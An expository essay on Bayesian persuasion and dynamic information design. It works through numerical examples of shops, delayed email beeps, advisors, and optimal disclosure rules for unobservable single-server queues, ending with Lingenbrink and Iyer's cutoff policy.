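# Bayesian persuasion in dynamic settings: can an information policy stay optimal as a queue evolves?

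## What are persuasion by commitment and a queue of strategic customers?

Bayesian persuasion is the branch of economic theory that studies how a sender can influence a receiver through information alone. The sender chooses what the receiver will learn about an uncertain fact, but cannot pay, punish or force anyone. The receiver knows what the sender wants, updates beliefs correctly and then does whatever looks best. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the theory its standard form and showed that the sender can often still gain. *Information Design*, a survey by Bergemann and Morris (2019), lists later applications, including school grades, voter mobilisation, traffic routing and bank stress tests.

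Waiting lines are a natural application because the provider knows how long the line is and customers often don't. Examples include callers on hold with a call centre and applicants on a housing office's waiting list. These customers are strategic, meaning that they weigh the value of the service against the expected wait and stay away if the wait looks too long. Their estimate of the wait depends on what the provider tells them.

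In the original persuasion model, the sender discloses information once, about a fact that does not change. A queue's length changes over time, partly in response to what the sender discloses. The open question is whether a disclosure rule that persuades an arriving customer will keep working as the queue changes.

### Persuasion about a fixed fact

Take a shop and a customer who is deciding whether to visit. The line is either short or long, and this is the state. A visit is worth +1 to the customer if the line is short and −1 if it is long, while staying away is worth 0. Shop and customer share a prior, a probability of 0.3 that the line is short. The shop wants visitors whatever the line. (In Kamenica and Gentzkow's version a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. The numbers are the same.)

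The shop controls only a signal rule, which fixes the probability of each message in each state. Commitment means that the shop chooses the rule before anyone knows the state, announces it, and cannot change it afterwards. Bergemann and Morris point out that the sender does not need to learn the state, as long as the messages depend on it. For example, a doctor can order a test of known accuracy without knowing what the patient has.

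If the shop discloses nothing, a visit is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to the customer, and nobody comes. If it always reveals the line, customers come only when the line is short, which is 30% of the time. Under the best rule, the shop says "join" whenever the line is short and with probability 3/7 when it is long, so customers come 60% of the time.

Counting days makes it easier to see why this works. Out of 100 days the line is short on 30, and customers hear "join" on all of them. It is long on 70, and customers hear "join" on 30 of those and "do not join" on the other 40. So "join" goes out on 60 days, half of them good. A customer who hears it expects exactly 0 from a visit, is indifferent, and comes. (The convention is that ties go to the sender; a shop that distrusts the convention can shade 3/7 down slightly and lose almost nothing.)

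The customer knows the rule and knows that the line is long 70% of the time, but still visits 60% of the time, so the shop is not deceiving anyone. The customer's average payoff under the shop's rule is 0 per day, the same as with no information, while full disclosure would raise it to 0.3.

The customer's beliefs after the message, the posteriors, must average to the prior, which limits what the shop can achieve. The customer puts probability 0.5 on a short line after "join" and probability 0 after "do not join", so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. No rule can make customers more optimistic on average, because customers who know the rule discount good news according to how readily the shop sends it.

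Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior by choosing a suitable signal rule. In each state, the probability of sending a signal is the posterior it should produce for that state, times the signal's overall probability, divided by the state's prior. For "join" when the line is long, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, which is the 3/7 above.

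The sender's problem is therefore to choose among spreads of beliefs, which can be solved with a graph of the shop's payoff against the customer's belief b that the line is short. The payoff is 0 for b below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. Its concave envelope is the smallest concave function that lies nowhere below it, like a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph. The envelope rises along the line 2b from 0 at b = 0 to 1 at b = 0.5, then stays at 1. The best payoff the sender can reach is the envelope's height at the prior, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The best rule produces the posteriors 0 and 0.5, which are the ends of the sloped segment.

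The drawing works because mixing two posteriors gives an expected payoff on the straight line between their payoffs, and the envelope consists of the highest such points. Persuasion gains nothing where the envelope touches the payoff, as it does when the prior is 0.5 or more and customers come anyway. More generally, revealing nothing is optimal if the payoff is concave in the belief, and full disclosure is optimal if it is convex.

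Under the best rule, a customer who hears "do not join" is certain that the line is long. If the shop sent that message on some short days, it could switch those days to "join", which would bring in more visitors and make "join" more credible. A customer who hears "join" is only just willing to come, since otherwise the shop could say "join" on a few more long days. If that customer later learns something unfavourable, they will therefore no longer want to join.

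### Why recommendations are enough

The shop in the example used two messages, one per action. It could not do better with a larger set, such as "empty", "quiet", "fairly busy" and "packed". Suppose customers come after any of the first three messages. Then the expected payoff from a visit is at least 0 after each of them. If the shop replaces all three with the single message "join", the expected payoff after "join" is a weighted average of those three payoffs, so it is also at least 0 and customers still come. Merging messages that lead to the same action never makes customers unwilling to take it, but splitting a message can, because one of the parts may carry bad news. The sender therefore loses nothing by issuing only recommendations, a result that economists treat as an instance of the revelation principle.

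A recommendation has to be one that people want to follow, and this requirement is the obedience constraint. Write x(short) and x(long) for the probabilities of "join" in each state. A customer who hears "join" is willing to come if

0.3 × x(short) × (+1) + 0.7 × x(long) × (−1) ≥ 0.

With x(short) = 1, this gives x(long) ≤ 3/7. A corresponding condition ensures that customers want to obey "do not join", and it holds easily here. These conditions are linear in the unknown probabilities, so even with many states and actions the sender's problem is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard methods solve quickly.

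Bergemann and Morris state that this argument assumes the sender can choose any signal rule, using information costs nothing, there is only one sender, and the setting is static. They also show that the more precise the receivers' own information is, the fewer outcomes the sender can bring about. The sender cannot influence a receiver who already knows the state, but weak private information may change nothing if it would not have altered the receiver's action by itself. Private information matters for queues because people waiting in one pick up information that the provider never sent.

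Without commitment, the shop could choose its message after looking at the line, and it would say "join" every time. Customers would expect this and learn nothing from the message. Lingenbrink (2019), in *Information Design in Service Systems and Online Markets*, makes the same point about a provider who wants everyone to join the queue. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that commitment is a strong assumption and defend it with examples: prosecutors whom the law requires to hand over favourable evidence, schools with a fixed grading policy, and medical trials that researchers must register before enrolling anyone. They also prove that a sender without commitment can never do better than one with it, so the 60% is still an upper bound where commitment is doubtful.

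### The single-server queue

The standard model of a waiting line, called M/M/1, has one server and random arrival and service times. Customers arrive in a Poisson process at rate λ, so the number arriving in any period of length s has mean λs and is independent of all earlier arrivals (University of Bristol, *Simple queueing models*, 2012). Service times are exponential with mean 1/μ. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so a service that has already lasted ten minutes has the same expected remaining time as one that has just begun.

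The length k counts everyone in the system, including the person being served. Under first come, first served (FCFS), the server takes customers in order of arrival, and a customer's position is their rank in that order. A customer in position k must wait for k services to finish, including their own. Each service takes 1/μ on average, so the expected wait is k/μ. If the service is worth V and each unit of waiting time costs C, a customer who can see the line joins when V ≥ Ck/μ, where k is their position on joining.

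Customers who cannot see the line have to reason about how long it usually is. Let p(k) be the long-run share of time that the length equals k. If everyone joins, the line grows from k to k + 1 at rate λp(k) and shrinks from k + 1 to k at rate μp(k+1). The length changes one step at a time, so it cannot cross upwards twice without crossing downwards in between, and over a long stretch the two rates must agree:

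λp(k) = μp(k+1).

This is the balance equation. If only a fraction x(k) of the customers who arrive when the queue has length k join, the left side becomes λx(k)p(k). A disclosure rule affects the queue through x(k).

The equation determines the whole steady state. Each p(k) is λ/μ times p(k−1), as long as people keep joining. If nobody joins once the length reaches a cap K, p(k) is proportional to (λ/μ)^k for k from 0 to K. With λ = μ = 1 and K = 2, the lengths 0, 1 and 2 each occur a third of the time.

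Little's law connects lengths with waits. The average number of people in the system, L, equals the rate at which they enter times their average time there, W:

L = λW.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof. Suppose N customers arrive over a period T that starts and ends with an empty system, and A is the area under the graph of the line's length over that period. Then the average length is L = A/T, the entry rate is N/T, and the average wait is W = A/N, so L equals the entry rate times W. The law holds because a person who adds one to the count is also adding minutes to the total wait. The proof makes no assumption about the order of service.

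In the example with a cap of 2, the average length is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1. Customers enter only when the length is 0 or 1, so the entry rate is 2/3. Dividing the average length by this rate gives W = 3/2. Averaging the expected waits of those who join gives the same result, since half find nobody there and expect to wait 1, and half find one person ahead and expect to wait 2.

*Dynamic Market Design* (Che, 2026) uses this case to show how information can affect a queue. Suppose V = 1.75C. A customer who sees one person ahead expects a wait costing 2C and leaves. A customer who is told only "join", and knows this means zero or one person ahead, expects a cost of 1.5C and stays. The provider fills the second place by pooling a good state with a bad one, as the shop did.

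That calculation used p(k), the long-run share of time with k people in the system, as the probability that an arriving customer finds k people there. The two can differ. If patients come to a clinic exactly every ten minutes and each visit takes exactly five, the doctor is busy half the time, yet every patient walks into an empty room. Wolff (1982), in *Poisson Arrivals See Time Averages*, proved that with Poisson arrivals, the fraction of arrivals who find the system in a given state equals the fraction of time it spends there. The one substantive condition is that future arrivals are independent of the system's states up to the present. Customers may still change the system by entering it. An arriving customer's prior, before any message, is therefore the steady-state distribution.

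### What changes when customers make the line

In the shop example, the prior of 0.3 was given. In a queue, the prior depends on how earlier customers behaved, and the sender's rule shapes that behaviour, so Lingenbrink describes the prior as determined endogenously. The effect can be large when the shop's numbers are applied to an actual queue.

In this example, seven customers arrive per hour on average, and the server finishes three per hour while busy. The line counts as short when the system is empty and long otherwise, and the payoffs are still +1 and −1. Under full disclosure, customers join only an empty system, so the number of customers in it is always 0 or 1. If p(n) is the long-run probability of n customers, the balance equation is 7p(0) = 3p(1), which gives p(0) = 0.3. This matches the shop's prior, and 30% of arrivals join.

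Suppose the provider applies the static recipe and says "join" to 3/7 of those who arrive when the line is long. While anyone is in the system, customers join at 7 × 3/7 = 3 an hour, the same rate at which the server can work. The balance equation then gives every length from 1 upwards the same probability. Infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1, so no steady state exists. The line reaches ever greater lengths, the share of time it is empty falls towards zero, and no sensible customer would follow a recommendation to join.

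The provider can get at most about 2.5 of the seven customers who arrive each hour to join. In a steady state, customers enter as fast as they leave, which is 3(1 − p(0)) an hour. At most 7p(0) of them an hour found the system empty. Obedience requires that at least half of those who join found it empty, so 7p(0) must be at least 1.5(1 − p(0)). This gives p(0) ≥ 3/17, so entries cannot exceed 3 × 14/17 an hour. The provider reaches this bound by saying "join" to 3/14 of those who come when the line is long, half the static figure.

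Silence also has a different effect, since it cannot keep everyone away for good. If nobody joined, the line would be empty and therefore worth joining. In equilibrium, each customer joins with a probability that leaves the system empty half the time, which brings in 1.5 an hour.

| What customers learn | Share joining if the prior stays at 0.3 | Share joining if customers make the line |
|---|---|---|
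| Nothing | 0% | 21% |
| The true state | 30% | 30% |
| The best recommendation | 60% | 35% |

Persuasion still helps in the queue, but the gain over full disclosure shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 5. Each extra customer whom the provider persuades to join a long line makes short lines rarer, and the message "join" was worth following because the line might be short. Che notes the same effect for caps, where customers' willingness to join a longer line makes every shorter length less frequent. The provider is in effect choosing the prior and the signal rule together. The problem remains tractable because the balance equation and the obedience constraint are both linear in the probabilities p(k), which can be treated as the unknowns.

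The other difficulty is that a customer who has joined the queue can leave at any moment, whereas the judge in the static model decides only once. The customer also keeps learning as time passes, even if the provider says nothing more. *Optimal Queue Design* (Che and Tercieux, 2023) therefore requires obedience throughout the wait as well as when the customer decides whether to join. Under FCFS, the elapsed time supports two opposite inferences. Ten minutes without service suggest that the line was longer at the start than the customer had hoped. But some of the people ahead have probably left in that time, and nobody who came later can have overtaken. Which inference is stronger depends on the arrival and service rates, and under a different order of service the customer may not be able to draw the reassuring one.

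## What should a sender reveal when the state changes over time?

A customer in a queue learns things at many dates, whereas the shop's customer got one message and acted on it. Spreading messages over time does not by itself help a sender. When the fact is fixed and the receiver acts only at the end, a receiver who updates correctly reaches the same belief whether the evidence comes all at once or in instalments. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) shows that timing can matter when receivers update incorrectly. People who give their prior too little weight move towards 50:50 even after a message that contains no information, and a sender can exploit this by sending such a message before the real evidence.

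If receivers update their beliefs correctly, the timing of messages starts to matter when the state changes between messages or the receiver acts more than once. In the simplest such models, the state changes regardless of what receivers do.

### The delayed beep

In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) considers a worker who is tempted to check for email. Suppose emails arrive in a Poisson process at a rate of one per hour, starting from an empty inbox. The worker cannot see the inbox and stops to check it only when the probability that an email is waiting exceeds 0.5. The sender sees the inbox, controls the computer's beep and wants the worker to keep working for as long as possible.

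Suppose first that the computer never beeps. The probability that at least one email has arrived after t hours is 1 − e^(−t), which passes 0.5 at t = ln 2, or about 42 minutes. The worker therefore stops then, without being told anything. Their belief changes as time passes, whereas in the static model it changes only when the sender sends a message.

If the computer beeps whenever an email arrives, a worker who has heard nothing is sure that the inbox is empty. They work until the first email, which arrives after 60 minutes on average. This rule reassures the worker more than the sender needs, since the worker would keep working as long as they put the probability of a waiting email at 0.5 or less.

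As a compromise, each email can set off the beep with probability z. The worker's belief then climbs more slowly than under silence, and Ely derives an average working time of (1 − 0.5^(z/(1−z)))/z hours. The best z is about 0.8, which gives roughly 70 minutes.

The sender does much better with a beep that always sounds ln 2 hours (about 42 minutes) after the first email arrives. The average working time is then 60 + 42 = 102 minutes. No beep is possible for the first 42 minutes, and the worker's belief that an email has arrived climbs to 0.5, as it does under silence. If the worker has still heard nothing at some later time, the inbox must have been empty 42 minutes earlier, because an email already there would have set off the beep by now. The probability that one has arrived since is 1 − e^(−ln 2) = 0.5. The same calculation applies at every later moment until the beep sounds, so the belief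 stays at exactly 0.5 and the worker keeps working. When the beep sounds, the worker knows that an email has been waiting for 42 minutes and checks.

No other rule can get more than 102 minutes of work on average. The worker obeys only if the inbox is empty on at least half of the occasions when the worker is working at time t. It is empty with probability e^(−t), so the probability of working at time t cannot exceed either 2e^(−t) or 1. Adding up the smaller limit over all t gives ln 2 + 1 hours, the delayed beep's average. At every moment, the delayed beep gets as much work as the best single message could get then.

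Ely's general method treats the receiver's belief as the thing that the sender steers. In each period the sender's message splits the current belief b into posteriors that average to b, the receiver acts, and the belief then drifts to a new value f(b) before the next message. Let u(b) be the sender's payoff in one period, δ the discount factor (the weight on the next period relative to this one) and V(b) the value of the whole future. Then V solves

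V = cav[(1 − δ)u + δ(V∘f)],

where cav stands for the concave envelope from the static problem and V∘f is the value after the drift. The static sender drew the envelope over u alone. The dynamic sender draws it over a mixture of today's payoff and tomorrow's value. Starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side again and again leads to the solution.

In the email problem, V under the immediate beep is a straight line that falls to zero at b = 1. Applying the formula once puts a kink in this line at 0.5, so the line is not the solution and the immediate beep is not optimal. With very short periods, the true V is curved below 0.5, where any message would lose value, and straight from 0.5 to 1. The sender therefore stays silent until the belief reaches 0.5. Whenever the belief drifts a little higher, the sender splits it between 0.5 and 1. The jumps to 1 come at a rate of one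 an hour, and a beep with a fixed delay produces exactly these jumps.

The fixed delay depends on there being only two states. Ely also considers a worker who checks only when at least two emails are probably waiting. The sender should then delay the beep for the second email, but by less as time passes. A worker who has heard no beep knows that the second email had not arrived by some earlier moment. The first probably had, and this becomes more likely over time, so one more arrival would probably be enough to reach the threshold. At one email an hour, the delay starts at about 101 minutes and falls towards 42.

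Many states also switch back, as a long line does when it clears. If the state reverts often enough that its long-run probability is at or below the worker's threshold, the sender can stop sending messages once the belief reaches the threshold, and the worker stays for good. If the long-run probability is above the threshold, the sender also needs to bring back a worker who has stopped. Under the optimal rule, the sender issues an all-clear every time the state reverts and sometimes when it has not, but just rarely enough that the worker is still willing to start again.

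### Disclosing just enough for today

The delayed beep is a greedy policy, meaning that the sender gets the most it can at each date and reveals no more than this requires. In *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014) study when such a policy is also optimal for a patient sender. In their model, an advisor watches a state that follows a Markov chain, so its next value depends only on its present one and on chance. In each round the advisor sends a message, an investor decides whether to invest, and the advisor earns a fixed fee if they do. The investor is short-sighted and invests whenever the expected payoff in that round is at least zero. This assumption fits a stream of different investors, or a crowd in which nobody's choice affects what the advisor does later.

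When the investor would invest anyway, the greedy advisor says nothing. Otherwise, it recommends investing as often as it can while keeping the investor willing to follow the recommendation. It does this by recommending investment in the good states and in some bad ones, starting with the least harmful. The advisor can follow this rule without knowing the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

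Staying silent is always optimal when the investor is already willing to invest, because the advisor can reveal tomorrow anything it might have revealed today. When the investor is unwilling, disclosure can earn the advisor a fee now, but it uses up part of the advisor's informational advantage if today's state helps predict tomorrow's.

With two states, Renault and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal for every starting belief. With more than two states, they restrict attention to chains in which shocks arrive at random. The state stays the same between shocks, and each shock draws a new state from a fixed distribution, regardless of the old state. If the investor's initial belief is close enough to this distribution, the greedy policy is optimal with any number of states. From other starting beliefs, there is an optimal policy that becomes greedy after a finite but random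 time.

The results are sharper for three states under the same kind of chain. If only one state is bad, the greedy policy is always optimal. If two are bad, it is optimal as long as the expected gain from the good state, in the long-run distribution, at least offsets the expected loss from the milder bad state. If the good state is too rare for this, the greedy policy can fall short of the optimum.

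To put numbers on their counterexample, suppose investing pays 99 in the good state, −1 in the mild state and −99 in the severe one. The investor starts with a 2% belief in the good state and 98% in the severe one. In each round, a shock moves the state to mild with probability one half. A greedy advisor recommends investing with probability 4%, pooling the 2% of good cases with an equal share of severe ones. In the other 96% of cases, the investor learns that the state is severe and never invests again, because the state can only stay severe or become mild.

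Suppose instead that the advisor says nothing in the first round. The belief drifts to 1% good, 50% mild and 49% severe. One good case is now enough to offset 99 mild ones, so the advisor can bring about investment with probability 50.5%. With a discount factor of 0.8, the advisor earns at most 0.2 of a fee in total under the greedy policy, but 0.4 from the second round alone after one round of silence.

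Renault and colleagues describe this example as fairly extreme and remark that, with three states, the greedy policy may fail only if the advisor is very patient, the state is very persistent and the two bad states are almost equally bad. That is hard to reconcile with the counterexample, in which shocks come every other round on average and one bad state is far worse than the other, so the condition on the long-run distribution is a safer guide to whether the greedy policy will fail.

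The greedy policy also may not be optimal when there are more than two actions, even with two states. Ely adds a third level of output to the email example, so the worker produces 5/4 when certain that the inbox is empty, 1 when unsure but still working, and 0 after stopping. The sender now benefits from keeping the worker certain of an empty inbox for a while. The optimal policy starts with occasional alarms, some of them false, so that the worker can be sure the inbox is empty until one sounds. After an alarm, the sender stays silent for a while and then switches to the delayed beep.

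Short-sighted receivers act only on their current belief, so promises about later messages don't affect what they do now. A sender who solves the problem again later, starting from the receiver's belief at that time, therefore has no reason to depart from the original plan. This makes commitment easy in one respect, but the receiver must still trust the rule that generates each message.

### A sender who is still learning

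Senders often do not know the state either, at least at first. *Persuading while Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) studies a sender who privately gathers evidence about a product while short-lived receivers arrive one after another and decide whether to adopt it. An example is a government that promotes a vaccine before its effectiveness is clear. Once one receiver has adopted, the sender can keep the public belief fixed by revealing nothing more, so every later receiver adopts too.

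In a two-period example, high and medium effectiveness are equally likely at the start, and receivers adopt if the probability of high effectiveness is at least 0.72. The sender's first signal is correct with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 4/5. If the sender is greedy and maximizes adoption in the first period, receivers adopt with probability 53%. No further adoption is possible in the second period, because only cases with a bad first signal remain, and a good second signal would raise the probability of high effectiveness to just 0.57. If the sender instead stays silent in the first period and uses both signals in the second, receivers adopt with probability 64%, but a period later.

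The best choice therefore depends on how much less a delayed adoption is worth. Arieli and colleagues find that greed is optimal if adoption in the second period is worth less than about 0.62 of adoption in the first, and silence is optimal if it is worth more than about 0.955. Between those values, the sender should persuade in the first period, but less than it could. Greed is always optimal if the second signal is either worthless or perfect. If the signal is worthless, the sender has no reason to wait. If it is perfect, the greedy sender can still win over the remaining good cases later, so it loses no adoptions by starting early.

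They also prove that if the sender's belief follows a random walk and the sender is impatient enough, it should reveal everything it knows in each period until adoption. Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, study a continuous-time sender that can blur an incoming stream of evidence and choose when to stop it, with delay becoming more and more costly. The optimal policy never blurs the evidence, although holding back part of the truth was the shop's only means of persuasion. This sender persuades only by choosing when to stop.

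### When the receiver looks ahead

A receiver who cares about the future will consider what they might learn later, so a promise of information can be a reason to wait or a reward for continuing.

Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, study a receiver who must decide when to take an irreversible step. In one application, the receiver is a regulator who can recall a drug. Public evidence about the drug changes over time, but only tests can reveal a hidden fact about its safety. The firm designs the tests and must publish the results. It wants any recall to happen later than the regulator would like.

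A two-year example shows what commitment adds. Suppose the drug is harmful with probability 0.6, and a recall is worth +1 to the regulator if the drug is harmful and −1 if it is safe. A recall next year is worth 0.9 times as much as one now. An immediate recall is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the regulator will wait only for a test worth at least 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 next year. The firm can commit to a test that exposes the harm with an overall probability of about 22% and otherwise lets the drug pass. It then sells the drug for certain this year and with a probability of about 78% next year.

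If the firm cannot commit to a future test, next year it will prefer one that exposes the harm with probability 20%, which is just enough to prevent a recall when the harm is not exposed. That test is worth 0.2 to the regulator next year but only 0.18 today, so the regulator will not wait for it. The regulator would wait if the firm could commit to a probability about two percentage points higher. Because it can't, the firm has to run the 20% test now and may lose this year's sales.

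In the full model, time is continuous and the horizon is infinite. If the firm can commit to a disclosure policy, its best policy is to disclose everything after a delay. If it can't commit and its interests are far from the regulator's, it "pipets" information. It stays silent until the regulator is about to act, then releases tiny doses of evidence. Each dose either proves the harm or lowers the regulator's suspicion just enough to keep them waiting. The regulator gains nothing from this. If their interests are close, the firm will also want a recall once the public evidence is bad enough. Its promise to disclose everything at that point is therefore credible without commitment, and the regulator also benefits.

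When a sender wants the receiver to act early, the receiver waits because they expect more information, and the sender then releases it sooner to prompt them to act. In the equilibrium that Orlov and colleagues describe, the sender discloses everything at the outset, which can leave the sender worse off than having no information to disclose. For some parameter values, a sender with commitment would send one imprecise message at the start and nothing afterwards, but a sender without commitment cannot credibly promise to stay quiet.

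Information can also persuade people to keep working. In *Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020), a worker faces a task of uncertain length, and a principal who knows the length decides what to tell the worker over time. Suppose the worker gains 10 from finishing and loses 1 for each hour of work. The task takes 6 hours if it is easy and 14 if it is hard, and it is easy with probability 0.3. The worker would not start a task known to be hard. With no further information, the expected payoff is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.6, so the worker would not start then either.

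These payoffs are four times the shop's, so the sender can use the same rule and announce "probably easy" 60% of the time. This announcement raises the worker's belief to 0.5 and gets them started. After four hours, a hard task has ten hours left and the reward is worth ten hours of work, so from then on the sender can admit that the task is hard and the worker will still finish it. If the sender admitted this after two hours, the worker would quit, because twelve hours of work would remain for a reward worth ten. As long as no news comes, the worker has no reason to stop, because each hour worked brings the end nearer whether the task is easy or hard.

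Ely and Szydlowski find that under the optimal policy, the sender first discloses information that makes the worker optimistic, then says nothing about the difficulty until the hard task is within reach. Without commitment, the worker would disregard the initial announcement, as with the shop's "join", and stay at home.

Later papers on motivating effort qualify the case for holding news back. Liu (2021), in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards*, shows that disclosure in stages is strictly better than a single early disclosure under some conditions, such as when the principal is less patient than the agent and so wants the effort early. For an agent who is experimenting, Chen and Liu (2026) find that the choice between gradual and one-shot disclosure depends on how averse the principal is to risk in the stopping time. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025), in *Feedback Design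 in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, study a principal who also designs the rewards and find that in some settings the optimal policy still begins with a long phase of no feedback.

*Dynamic Information Provision* (Ball, 2023) studies a sender who observes a persistent but changing state and a long-lived receiver who repeatedly chooses actions that affect them both. The sender's optimal policy is to report the state with a delay that shrinks over time and eventually disappears. The sender uses these increasingly timely reports to reward the receiver for making choices that suit the sender early on, whereas the delay in the email beep keeps a short-sighted worker just willing to continue.

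Even a receiver who knows today's state can be influenced by a threat to withhold information about future states. Both this threat and the promise to reward cooperation with information depend on commitment. Without it, the sender would have no reason to provide the reward once the receiver had cooperated.

### When actions move the state

Emails arrive whether or not the worker checks, and the advisor's market moves whether or not anyone invests. Sun and Nayyar (2025) point out in *Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems* that earlier work on short-sighted receivers also generally assumes that receivers' actions don't affect the state. In a queue they do, because every customer persuaded to join lengthens the line.

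Sun and Nayyar allow receivers' actions to affect the state, and solve the sender's problem backwards from the last period with a series of linear programs. When receivers are short-sighted, this gives the sender's best policy; when they are forward-looking, it gives a policy they will obey but that may not be the best. The method also works only if everyone's shared information determines the belief about the hidden state regardless of the sender's policy. This holds, for example, when everyone learns the previous period's state. It does not hold for customers who never see the line, because their prior depends on the sender's policy.

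The results on greedy disclosure do not carry over directly to queues either. A queue can have many lengths, and its length moves up or down one step at a time, whereas the shocks in Renault and colleagues' model redraw the state from scratch. A greedy provider would also ignore how today's joiners affect later customers, an effect the advisor in that model never has to consider.

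## What should an arriving customer be told about the queue?

Lingenbrink and Iyer (2019), in *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms in Unobservable Queues*, find the best disclosure policy for a queue whose length depends on what customers are told. Their provider runs a single-server queue, charges everyone the same fee and maximises revenue, although Che describes its aim as customer welfare. Because the fee is fixed, revenue is proportional to throughput, so the provider wants as many people as possible to join. Customers cannot see the queue. Each receives one message on arrival and either joins or leaves for good, and anyone who joins stays until the end of service. Lingenbrink's thesis contains a full version with proofs.

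A small example shows how the solution works. On average, one customer arrives per hour and the server finishes one per hour while busy. Waiting costs 1 per hour, and the service is worth 1.5 after the fee, so λ = μ = C = 1 and V = 1.5. A customer who finds the system empty expects to wait one hour and gains 0.5 by joining. With one person ahead, the expected wait is two hours, and the customer loses 0.5 by joining. With two ahead, the loss is 1.5.

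### How the rule produces the prior

Under the provider's disclosure rule, customers join with some probability x(k) when the queue length is k. As in the earlier queue example, these probabilities determine the steady-state distribution of queue length, which is also an arriving customer's prior and so affects who joins. In equilibrium, customers who expect everyone else to join with these probabilities are willing to do the same.

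If the provider says nothing, every customer joins with the same probability q, whatever the queue's length, and p(k) = (1 − q)q^k. The average length is q/(1 − q), and by Little's law the expected wait is 1/(1 − q) hours. In equilibrium customers are indifferent between joining and not joining, so 1/(1 − q) = 1.5, which gives q = 1/3 and a throughput of 1/3 per hour.

For general values, customers join a silent provider's queue at rate λ or μ − C/V, whichever is smaller. *Information Asymmetry in Queues with Strategic Customers* (Zheng and Hasenbein, 2025) uses this formula as its benchmark. Once λ is above μ − C/V, further demand doesn't help the provider, because if twice as many customers arrive, each joins half as often.

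This calculation assumes that customers know the arrival rate. Zheng and Hasenbein also consider customers who have their own beliefs about it. If everyone in the example thought that two customers arrived per hour, each would join with probability 1/6, and throughput would be half what it is when they know the truth. Zheng and Hasenbein find that a manager who wants revenue should always reveal the true arrival rate to pessimistic customers, who overestimate it. In other cases, whether to reveal the rate depends on the parameter values.

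Now suppose the provider always reveals the length. Customers join only an empty system, so p(0) = p(1) = 1/2 and throughput is 1/2 per hour. Everyone who joins expects to wait one hour but would have accepted an hour and a half. A provider who wants more throughput can use that spare half hour to get some customers to join when the system is not empty.

### From a signal rule to a linear program

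Two messages are enough, even though the provider could use any number and randomize among them at each queue length. In the static problem, this follows from merging messages that lead to the same action. In a queue, merging could change the steady state and therefore the prior, so Lingenbrink's proof takes an extra step. If customers choose at random whether to join after hearing some message, the provider can make the random choice for them and include the result in the message. Every message then leads either to joining or to leaving, and the provider can merge each group into one message. Customers still join with the same probability at each length, so the steady state and the prior stay the same.

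A rule is now just a list of numbers x(k), the probability of saying "join" at each length. The problem is still awkward in this form, because the balance equation gives

p(k) = p(0) × (λ/μ)^k × x(0) × x(1) × … × x(k−1).

The obedience constraints weight payoffs by these probabilities, so they contain long products of the unknowns. Lingenbrink and Iyer avoid the products by choosing the steady state p(k) directly, then computing the rule from x(k) = μp(k+1) / (λp(k)).

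Some distributions do not correspond to any rule, because x(k) has to lie between 0 and 1. This requires, for every k,

0 ≤ μp(k+1) ≤ λp(k).

These are the balance inequalities. They loosen the balance equation for a queue that everyone joins, since some arrivals may now stay away.

The obedience constraint for "join" also becomes simple. Customers join from length k at rate λx(k)p(k), which equals μp(k+1), and each of them expects a payoff of V − C(k+1)/μ. Adding up over all lengths, joining is worthwhile on average if

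p(1)(μV − C) + p(2)(μV − 2C) + p(3)(μV − 3C) + … ≥ 0.

Only the average wait matters to these customers; people who also dislike variable waits would need a different constraint. For "do not join", the provider turns customers away from length k at rate λp(k) − μp(k+1). They are content to leave if the sum over k = 0, 1, 2, … of

(λp(k) − μp(k+1)) × (V − C(k+1)/μ)

is at most 0. The probabilities must also add up to 1. Finally, the server completes μ services per hour whenever anyone is present, so throughput is μ(1 − p(0)), and the provider wants the system to be empty as rarely as possible.

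Everything in the problem is now linear in the p(k). There are infinitely many unknowns, one for each possible length, but the example is small enough to solve by hand. Its "join" constraint is

0.5p(1) ≥ 0.5p(2) + 1.5p(3) + 2.5p(4) + …

It follows that p(2) + p(3) + … cannot exceed p(1), and the first balance inequality implies that p(1) cannot exceed p(0). The server is therefore busy with probability at most 2p(0). Since the busy and idle probabilities sum to 1, p(0) must be at least 1/3, and no rule can achieve a throughput above 2/3.

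The distribution p(0) = p(1) = p(2) = 1/3 reaches this limit. The rule that produces it is x(0) = x(1) = 1 and x(2) = 0, so the provider says "join" when fewer than two people are in the system and "do not join" when there are two. This is the queue with a cap of 2 from Che's example, where those who join expect to wait 1.5 hours, which here is exactly the longest wait they will accept. Anyone who hears "do not join" can work out that two people are ahead and that joining would mean an expected wait of three hours.

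### Why the best rule is a cutoff

The solution in the example is a cutoff policy, and Lingenbrink and Iyer prove that some cutoff policy is always optimal. Customers can also obey a rule that has no cutoff. Suppose the provider always says "join" at length 0, a quarter of the time at length 1, and always at length 2. The lengths 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and throughput is 0.6. Customers who hear "join" are indifferent.

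This provider turns most people away when one person is ahead, then admits everyone when two are ahead. It could instead say "join" half the time at length 1 and never at length 2. The probability of 0.1 at length 3 moves to length 2, so the distribution becomes 0.4, 0.4, 0.2. Throughput is still 0.6, since the system is empty as often as before, but the average wait is shorter and customers now strictly prefer to obey. The provider can therefore say "join" more often at length 1. If it always does so, the policy becomes the cutoff of 2 and throughput rises to 2/3.

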